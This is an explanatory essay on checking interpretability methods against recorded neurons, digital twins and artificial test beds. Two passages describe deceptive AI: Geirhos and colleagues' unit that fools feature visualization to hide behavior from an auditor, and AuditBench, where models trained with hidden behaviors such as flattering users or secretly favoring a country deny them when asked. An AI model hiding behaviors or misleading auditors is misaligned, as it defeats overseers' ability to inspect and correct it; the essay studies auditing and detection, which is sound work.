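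The team then searched for the phrases of one to three words with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarize them, for example as "food preparation". They generated sentences from each candidate summary and checked that the voxel's model responded to them. *Letting the neural code speak* essentially stops at this step, but Antonello and colleagues went on to generate new stories in which each paragraph matched one voxel's description, and scanned the volunteers again while they read the stories.

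The descriptions were right often enough to be useful, since 41 of the 51 voxels tested responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, well below the achievable maximum, which the team estimated at 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

The ten failures show the limits of checking a description against the model. The paragraphs matched their descriptions closely, and the models had generally predicted stronger responses to them. But the models' predicted responses to the paragraphs correlated only weakly with the voxels' actual responses, at 0.19 on average. Antonello and colleagues concluded that the models were the main cause of the failures, even though they had selected voxels with accurate models.

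Comparing two models of the same voxel, built from the same brain scans but different language models, gave a better warning sign. Voxels responded more strongly to their paragraphs when the two models ranked phrases similarly. Researchers could run the same check on the V4 descriptions by scoring the generated pictures on a second twin with different features, but they would still need to record from real neurons. In a later experiment on small regions of prefrontal cortex, the team kept only descriptions that met a stability threshold. In one volunteer, 47 of 73 regions responded significantly, but only 21 of 128 did in the other.

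The experiment also shows why a description that excites its target region may still need to be tested on other regions. Three regions known to respond to places each got a description, and the paragraphs written for any one region excited all three. The team then looked for descriptions that should excite one region while keeping responses in the other two low. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods", unexpectedly, for another. The third description, about spatial positions and directions, again excited all three, so although it did excite its target region, it didn't identify anything special about that region.

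A description can also be too narrow and still pass the test. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain specializes in birthdays and think the voxel more likely responds to social gatherings. A story about a birthday would excite the voxel in either case, so only a story about another kind of gathering could show which description is right.

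### What the inside of a twin can reveal

Describing the images that most excite a neuron doesn't explain how the digital twin predicts the neuron's responses. Researchers can inspect the twin's computation directly, and they hope it will suggest how the brain produces those responses.

The small V4 models of Cowley and colleagues, with 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large one, make this easier. They began with similar filters, and each then combined them differently to produce its own preference. The team traced the calculation in one model neuron that detects dots and derived a testable hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-detecting neurons. But all the small models had learned to imitate the same large model, so some of the similarity between their early filters may come from that model and not from V4.

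An account like this would be more convincing if independently built twins had similar internal representations. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Hou and colleagues compared eight twins of mouse V1, trained on recordings from three freely moving mice. They froze each twin, showed it striped patterns, and trained a linear classifier to read the stripes' orientation from the twin's internal activity. The classifier chose among eight ranges of angle, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

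| Image-processing part of the twin | Correlation with recorded responses | Orientation accuracy | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional design | 0.527 | 78% | 0.908 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 61% | 0.906 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 62% | 0.820 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 60% | 0.785 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 41% | 0.865 |

The first two twins predict neurons almost equally well and detect faint patterns equally well, yet orientation is much easier to read from one than from the other. RegNet and AlexNet each do better than the other on one of the two tests. Across all eight designs, orientation tended to be easier to read from twins that predicted neurons better, with a correlation of 0.79, so a prediction score is informative about the inside of a twin but doesn't determine it. A linear classifier detects only information that can be separated linearly, so AlexNet's twin may contain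 more information about orientation than the 41% score reflects. A twin also may not use all the information a classifier can find.

Twins can disagree even when they share a design. In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* (2024), Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues trained the same V1 model three times from different random starting weights. With the type of readout that most recent models use, the copies' predicted responses correlated at 0.76. The team then measured four standard properties of each neuron in each copy, such as how sharply it was tuned to orientation and how much a larger pattern suppressed it. They divided the typical disagreement between two copies by the typical distance of a neuron from the average neuron:

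NMAE = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ |xᵢ − x̄|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are neuron i's values in the two copies, and x̄ is the average over neurons. Identical copies would score 0, and unrelated values would score about 1.4 if they followed a bell curve. The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. Two copies would therefore give noticeably different lists of the neurons that large patterns suppress most.

An older type of readout predicted the recordings less accurately but gave more consistent values, from 0.50 to 0.78. Choosing the twin that predicts best can therefore make the descriptions of individual neurons less reproducible. The team also sorted neurons into groups by their readout weights, as researchers do when looking for functional cell types, and found that the groups changed considerably from copy to copy. One reason is that the core's output channels are redundant. The team could delete a third to a half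 of them without losing accuracy, so a readout can build the same prediction in many ways.

Restricting the readout can expose such differences. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) allowed only a few of a network's units to contribute to the prediction of each neuron. This distinguished trained networks from networks with random weights more clearly than allowing many units to contribute. With enough units, even features that don't resemble the neuron's own can combine to give a good prediction.

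Sparse autoencoders might give researchers cleaner features to examine than a twin's raw units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features they find in vision models as hypotheses, to be tested by controlled experiments and by changing the features to see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Few researchers seem to have tried this on twins that predict responses to images. The nearest example, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), put a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a model trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. But POYO+ takes in neural activity and predicts quantities such as running speed and pupil position, so its features describe patterns in the recordings rather than the images that excite a neuron.

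Anyone who tries it should include simpler methods. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reported that the directions found by a sparse autoencoder were more interpretable than single units by the paper's measure, but that K-means, a basic clustering method, did better than the autoencoder. It would also make sense to keep only the features that reappear in retrained twins. A feature that appears in one copy but not in another of equal accuracy probably reflects the starting weights more than the mouse.

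### A complete test of a description

For neuron 7, the imagined mouse neuron, a language model might write "a curved stroke ending in a bright corner", which fits the neuron's MEI. The varied images suggested a rival description, "a curved edge with fine texture on one side", which also fits. The experimenters can't choose between the descriptions using pictures that fit both, so they need curved strokes with a corner but no texture, and curved edges with fine texture but no corner.

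Researchers comparing two descriptions should make the same number of pictures for each, use the twin to adjust position and size equally for both, and keep the angle fixed if a description specifies one. They should also decide in advance to compare the average response over all the pictures, since counting only the best one favors whichever description produces a lucky picture.

The recording time is manageable. Suppose neuron 7's true responses average 4 for the first description and 7 for the second. Its trial-to-trial variance is 12, and differences among the pictures for one description might add 4 to the variance, giving a standard deviation of 4. The difference of 3 is then 0.75 standard deviations, and the earlier formula for repeats gives 28 pictures per description, each shown once. With 28 showings of the MEI for comparison, the test takes about 76 seconds per neuron, or 63 minutes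 for 50 neurons. The pictures for the other 49 neurons serve as controls without adding recording time.

If neuron 7 responds with 7 to the textured edges and 4 to the plain corners, the result favors the rival description, even though the first might have passed every test on the twin. If both sets of pictures produce responses of about 4 while the MEI produces 8, both descriptions have missed something. If pictures made for neighboring neurons with overlapping receptive fields also produce a response of 7, the textured-edge description may be true of neuron 7 without distinguishing it from the cells around it.

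## What a check against real neurons can establish about an interpretability method

In an inception loop, a computer produces everything except the animal's response. How far that response can serve as ground truth for the interpretability method that produced the image or the description depends on what the method is meant to show.

### Responses, everyday behavior and mechanism

If a method describes a unit as a detector of shiny round objects, that description implies something about how the unit responds to a particular image, such as a photograph of a glass marble. It also implies something about how the unit responds across ordinary photographs, most of which show nothing shiny and round. And it may suggest how the network produces the response, for example by combining a circle detector with a detector of bright highlights.

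A description can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The marble may excite the unit, but any dull coin may excite it too. Even if the unit responds only to shiny round objects, it may do so without a circle detector.

Experimenters can check a claim about a neuron's response to an image by showing the image repeatedly and averaging the neuron's firing. This measurement is noisy and limited to the images they have time to show, but it doesn't depend on any model.

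Testing a claim about a neuron's everyday behavior takes a wide sample of images, because you can't tell from strong responses alone that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an artificial neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three pictures that activate it fit both "pet" and "animal", so both descriptions get a perfect score if the test is limited to those pictures. A score that also penalizes a description for fitting pictures that leave the neuron silent is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". The paper then checked 18 scores by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad. Only five, including ordinary correlation, passed both checks.

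Testing a wide sample of images is practical even with real neurons. Experimenters could withhold 1,000 photographs from both the predictive model and the method they are testing, then show each one once, which takes 15 minutes for all the recorded cells together. Neuron 7 has a noise ceiling of 0.5, so a description that correlates at 0.3 with its true average responses would correlate at 0.15 with the recorded ones, nearly five times the chance variation of about 0.03.

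Recordings reveal very little about mechanism. Two digital twins can predict a neuron's responses equally well and still differ internally, and the brain may compute those responses in yet another way. Wiring diagrams have helped only slightly so far. Ding and colleagues, for example, found only a small difference between connected and unconnected pairs of neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that methods for characterizing single neurons tend not to address how those neurons contribute to perception and behavior.

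### From a well-predicted cell to an artificial network

To get from a recording to a conclusion about an interpretability method, researchers need four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts this cell | Photographs kept out of training | Good for most V1 neurons in the macaque twins, but only about half of V4 neurons |
| This image excites the cell most | The image and its rivals, shown to the animal | Most mouse V1 neurons responded more to their MEIs than to the rivals |
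| This reading of the image is right | New images that separate the reading from other readings, shown to the animal | Few tests, such as the composite images in mouse V1 |
| The method will work on an artificial network | The same method on artificial units | None from neurons alone |

No experiment can fully establish the second claim, because the animal sees only a few rival images. Researchers often test the third claim on the twin alone, as in *Letting the neural code speak*.

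A loop's success depends on the predictive model and the search procedure together. For example, the model of the two-pixel neuron with weights (3, 4) was flawed, but a search restricted to smooth images still found an image that drove the neuron to 99% of its maximum. An experimenter would have counted this as a success, although the smoothness constraint had hidden the model's error.

Suppose an interpretability researcher runs the same smooth search on an artificial unit whose weights are those of the flawed model, (10, −3). The search returns the same image, which produces a response of 4.95. That is less than half of the unit's maximum of 10.4, although the same procedure was nearly perfect on the neuron. The researcher never learns that the unit responds to contrast between the pixels.

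Experimenters can partly separate the effects of the search procedure and the predictive model by changing one at a time. If two search procedures use the same model and one produces images that excite the neurons more, the difference must come from the search. Ponce and colleagues did something similar when they used one image generator with and without a predictive model. Even so, an inception loop partly tests the predictive model, which feature visualization doesn't have.

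There is some evidence that results carry over from artificial units to neurons. In Wang and Ponce's comparison of search algorithms, the best algorithm's lead was about the same on real neurons as on the noisiest artificial units. But its lead was about twice as large on artificial units without noise, and Xiao and Kreiman found that adding noise can change which algorithm does best. A ranking of methods on noisy neurons may therefore not hold for noiseless artificial units.

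### What neurons offer that artificial tests don't

The people who design an interpretability method have no influence over how a neuron works. But the designers of an artificial test have to decide what the right answer looks like, and they may build in the same assumptions as the method. For instance, if they plant features as separate directions in a network's activity, they favor methods that look for separate directions. A real neuron's behavior may not have a simple explanation for a method to find.

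The check is not fully independent, because experimenters still choose the cells and the images. When they keep only neurons that a digital twin predicts well, they select the ones that artificial networks can model best. A method could do well on those neurons and fail on the rest.

Ordinary trained networks have an untidiness that designed examples lack. For example, nobody designed the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Real neurons may be untidy too, since they arose through evolution and experience, but researchers can measure the network unit's response to any image exactly.

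The best reason to check a method against real neurons is that the check can prove it wrong. Without recordings, for example, Cowley and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt their V4 models' overconfident predictions for synthesized images.

Researchers could get much of this benefit from an artificial network by studying it as they would an animal. They could add noise to a unit's responses to 5,000 photographs, fit a twin to the noisy responses, compute an MEI on the twin, and test it on the unit. They could also compute the best image directly from the unit, which is impossible with a neuron, and measure how much more strongly it excites the unit than the twin's MEI does.

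But such a test may be too easy, because the twin, the image generator and the artificial unit may all have learned from ImageNet or similar photographs and may have the same weaknesses. A real neuron's visual experience came from other sources. Testing on real neurons also helps with a newer problem, that the answer may already be in a language model's training data. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, left two well-known examples out of their test for this reason. Results from a newly recorded neuron can't be in an existing model's training data, although the same is true of a randomly chosen unit in a new network.

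### Objections to using neurons

Experiments on neurons cover few cells, usually in one or two visual areas of a handful of animals. This limits conclusions about neurons in general but matters less for comparing methods. Walker and colleagues tested 150 MEIs in each mouse, which is plenty to detect a large difference between two methods.

Noise is a more serious problem. Repeating measurements reduces it but uses up recording time, and still can't distinguish two descriptions if the difference in response is tiny. One calculation would reveal the same difference in an artificial unit.

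A description can also fail in the animal because the predictive model was wrong, even if the method described that model correctly. Applying two methods to the same model makes the comparison fairer, though one method may still be less affected by the model's errors. Experimenters can repeat the comparison on a model with different features, or run the search directly on the neuron if the method allows it.

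Researchers don't know how a V4 neuron computes its response, so they can't use one to check whether an interpretability method has found the right computation. They need other test beds for claims about mechanism.

Neurons in visual cortex also differ from the units of a language model. Many brain circuits feed back on themselves, text can't change by tiny amounts as an image can, and a description of a language model's feature may involve meaning rather than shape. Antonello and colleagues' experiment with stories comes closer, but it measured blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Small artificial networks also differ from language models, though less so. Researchers still need to check a method on the kind of network they care about, whichever test bed they use.

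Finally, tests on real neurons don't cover deliberate deception, so a method that passes them all could still be fooled by a network designed to mislead it. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. The unit contains a small classifier that recognizes the synthetic images produced during the search and switches the unit's input from feathers to donuts. When they used such units to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They suggest that a company might one day use this trick to hide part of a model's behavior from an auditor, though they don't know whether this is realistic.

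### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can obtain a known mechanism by writing it themselves. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. These weights look unnatural, so InterpBench provides a collection of such networks retrained until their weights and activity look more ordinary, with each step of the program kept in the same component.

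Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test whether language models can explain a circuit, the set of components that together perform a task. Working on one component at a time, their system observes the component's activity, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal by altering the activity, and tries again if the test fails. It then gives the component one of five labels and describes its role in words.

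| Language model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Label accuracy overstates how well the models did. One of the five labels fits 72 of the 163 components, so a system that always chose it would score 44%. The weakest model got two thirds of the labels right, but its descriptions were mostly wrong. For the stronger models, Khan and colleagues traced most failures to testing. The models planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed or left a hypothesis unresolved, although their initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations. With neurons, too, proposing a description from a few images is much easier than testing it.

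The networks are small, with an average of two components per circuit, so success on them may not carry over to larger ones. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried a three-number addition circuit that earlier researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly. But for this circuit, the correct answers come from human analysis rather than a program.

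A known mechanism can also expose a fault in the score researchers use to judge their results. A common score for circuits is faithfulness, which measures how little a network's output changes when researchers replace all the signals outside the circuit with signals from another text, averages or zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took known circuits, swapped some of their parts for others, and compared altered circuits of equal size. They measured how often the better-scoring circuit was worse at reproducing the network's answers on new inputs.

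In ten InterpBench networks, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs when the replacement signals came from another text, and in 8.4% to 70.2% when they were zeros. In one network, the score computed with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the known one in 72% of comparisons. On average, those altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did.

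Geng and colleagues found the same problem in circuits that four automatic search methods produced for ordinary language models. When the replacement signals came from another text, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. They attribute the errors partly to these signals, which put the remaining components in conditions that do not normally occur. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the error in 96 of 100 selected cases.

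Their standard still judges a circuit by its behavior rather than its mechanism. They also measured that behavior with signals from another text substituted in, and some disagreement is inevitable because the score compares whole probability distributions while the standard compares only final answers. But gaps as large as 61 points are too big to dismiss for these reasons, and no recording from a neuron could have revealed them.

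### Planted features and behaviors

Researchers can plant known features in artificial data instead of building a whole network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each sample. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the samples and counted how many directions each one recovered.

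A method can reconstruct its data well and still find the wrong features. When every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Unsurprisingly, the autoencoders missed the rarest features, which appeared in about three of every million samples.

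Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on an ordinary language model, where nobody knows the true features. They compared trained autoencoders with versions whose important parts they had fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. Such scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

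The planted features in that experiment were independent of one another, unlike real ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger, more realistic data in which features can occur together or belong to broader categories. They reproduced the gap between reconstruction and true quality, and found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlap between features without learning them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 known features to check the scores themselves, since researchers can calculate an autoencoder's true quality only on synthetic models.

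Planting a behavior in a full-sized language model is more realistic, but less of the correct answer is then known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and to deny it when asked. Another language model then investigated each one with various tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which has the trained model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders helped little.

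The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. On models that had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool's advantage was modest, and it largely disappeared when the models had received stronger training not to confess. Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the document-trained models. They made almost no difference on the comparable conversation-trained ones. A researcher who had planted behaviors in only one way would have judged the tools differently. This supports the argument for testing methods on real neurons, since no experimenter has trained them to contain the answer.

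Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal accurate evidence without helping the investigator, because the investigator sometimes used the tool too little or failed to separate the evidence from noise. Similarly, a good image or feature is of little use if the person or model interpreting it draws the wrong conclusion.

An older benchmark tests only the step of writing a description. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions and had language models work out what each one did by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. One function gives the capital of any country except those in a certain region. Others contain noise. The best system of the time failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it found the general rule but missed a local exception. That score is out of date, but the exceptions are still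 a good test because a method that looks only at the strongest responses would never find them.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the reverse experiment and applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the chip used in early Apple and Atari computers while it started up three video games. They treated each game as a behavior and each transistor as a neuron.

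First they disabled one transistor at a time, the way neuroscientists study brain damage. Of these transistors, 1,565 had no effect when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors in this last group perform simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to be using at that moment, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them specialize in Donkey Kong.

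Next, they measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had clear tuning curves like those of visual neurons. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, so the obvious conclusion about their function was wrong even though the measurements were correct.

Other methods did somewhat better, but even together they did not explain how the chip works. An analysis of activity across all the transistors identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A method for tracing influence between regions found some true connections but missed an obvious one.

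Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips and brains differ in many ways. The chip has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer connections per element than a brain. They also say that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because the three games used many operations at once. But they argue that most of the differences between chips and brains should make the chip easier to understand, so methods that fail on it deserve little trust on the brain. They did not compute the input that would most activate a transistor, so the experiment doesn't test inception loops directly. It does show why even an accurate tuning curve is weak evidence of what a unit is for.

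The table compares what researchers can know independently in each test bed.

| Test bed | Response to one input | Everyday behavior | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neuron | Noisy, for images shown | From a wide sample | Very little |
| Ordinary trained network | Exact | From a wide sample | Usually unknown |
| Network compiled from a program | Exact | Fully known | Known |
| Data with planted features | Exact | Fully known | Known features, no computation |
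| Model with a planted behavior | Exact | Known only for that behavior | Unknown |
| Function with a known description | Exact or noisy | Fully known | Known, but not part of the test |
| Microprocessor | Exact | Fully known | Known |

### Stimulating the brain

Experimenters can learn more about what a neuron is for by changing its activity and watching what the animal does. In microstimulation, for example, they pass a small current through an electrode to activate nearby cells. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a network to plan such an experiment in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques.

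Their network arranges its units on a sheet, so that neighboring units respond to similar images, as neighboring cells in the cortex do. They compared the responses of the monkeys and the network to the same pictures to find where on the sheet the electrodes best fitted. They could then simulate a current by raising the activity of nearby units by

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γ · f, r_max) · exp(−d / λ)

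Here d is the distance from the electrode, f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into extra firing, and λ, which grows with the current, is the distance over which the effect fades. The resting rate r_base is 30 spikes per second, and r_max caps the increase at 200.

For each electrode, the team generated a series of seven images that should raise activity at that site step by step. The monkey saw one image from the series and then chose the more similar of the two end images. If the site's activity contributes to what the monkey sees, stimulating the site should shift the choices. The team used the network to find the sites and images with the largest predicted shifts, then tested those.

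In the first experiment, the predicted shifts correlated with the measured ones at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but the choices did not shift significantly overall. The second experiment used more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the recordings from the other had deteriorated. The choices shifted in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predictions was only 0.09. Neither experiment therefore produced both a significant overall shift and a substantial correlation with the predictions. Mehrer and colleagues also did not stimulate randomly chosen sites with random images for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the network's guidance contributed. They call the work a proof of principle and acknowledge both problems.

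A stronger version of this experiment could test a description in a way that recordings can't. If one description of a site mentions roundness and another mentions shine, the monkey could choose between a dull ball and a shiny box while experimenters stimulate the site. A shift toward the ball would suggest that the rest of the brain treats the site's activity as evidence of roundness. The current activates many cells at once, so the result would apply to the site as a whole. It would also show the effects of the activity, but not how the brain produces it. To study that, experimenters would have to silence the cells that send input to the site and check whether its responses change as the proposed mechanism implies.

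### A contest between two methods

Neurons are most useful for comparing methods, because a comparison needs only responses, which experimenters can measure well. Suppose one method describes a V4 neuron as responding to shiny round objects and another describes it as responding to dark discs on pale backgrounds. Photographs of eyes fit both descriptions, but experimenters could compare the two by measuring the neuron's responses to a glass marble on black cloth, which fits only the first, and a matte black disc on white paper, which fits only the second.

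*NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists a similar technique among the existing tools of neuroscience, in which experimenters choose stimuli for which rival models make the most different predictions. For two interpretability methods, the contest could run as follows:

1. The experimenters record responses to photographs and choose cells at random from those with reliable responses, before either method has described any of them.
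2. Both methods get the same recordings and the same twin, and each writes one description per cell.
3. Someone who doesn't know which method wrote which description makes images that fit one but not the other. The images for both have the same contrast, size and position.
4. Independent raters discard images that don't fit as intended. The twin has no say in this, since it could favor a description that shares its errors.
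5. The animal sees the remaining images in random order, along with each cell's MEI.
6. The experimenters compare the responses under a rule they fixed in advance.

For a difference of half a standard deviation, the earlier formula gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

so the animal has to see each image about 63 times, or 63 different images that fit each description if those vary little in their effect. For neuron 7, half a standard deviation is the difference between an average response of 8 and one of about 6.3. At 0.9 seconds per presentation, two images take just under two minutes per cell, and 50 cells take about 95 minutes.

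This gives an 80% chance of a significant result for each cell. To compare the methods, though, it is better to test more cells with fewer repeats. Suppose the first method is right about 65% of the cells and the second about the rest, with the same difference of half a standard deviation. A simple test is to count how many cells favor each method. With 50 cells, at least 33 must favor the same method for significance at the 5% level, and the first method would reach that number only about half the time.

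With 16 showings per image instead of 63, the same recording time covers 200 cells, four times as many. Each cell's result is now wrong about 8% of the time, but the first method needs only 115 of the 200 cells and would reach that number about 94% of the time. These figures assume that the cells are independent. Neighboring cells in one animal are not, so the experimenters should spread the cells over several animals.

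If a cell responds strongly to its MEI but weakly to both sets of images, both descriptions are wrong and the cell should count for neither method. Finding many such cells would itself be important, since one method could outperform the other while describing few cells correctly.

Researchers could then compare the same two methods on units of an ordinary vision network, where each image needs to be shown only once, and on networks whose mechanism is known. If the same method does better in every test, researchers have some reason to trust it on a network whose mechanism they don't know. If it does better on neurons but worse on artificial units, its advantage may come from handling noise or the twin's errors, neither of which matters when researchers can compute a unit's response exactly.
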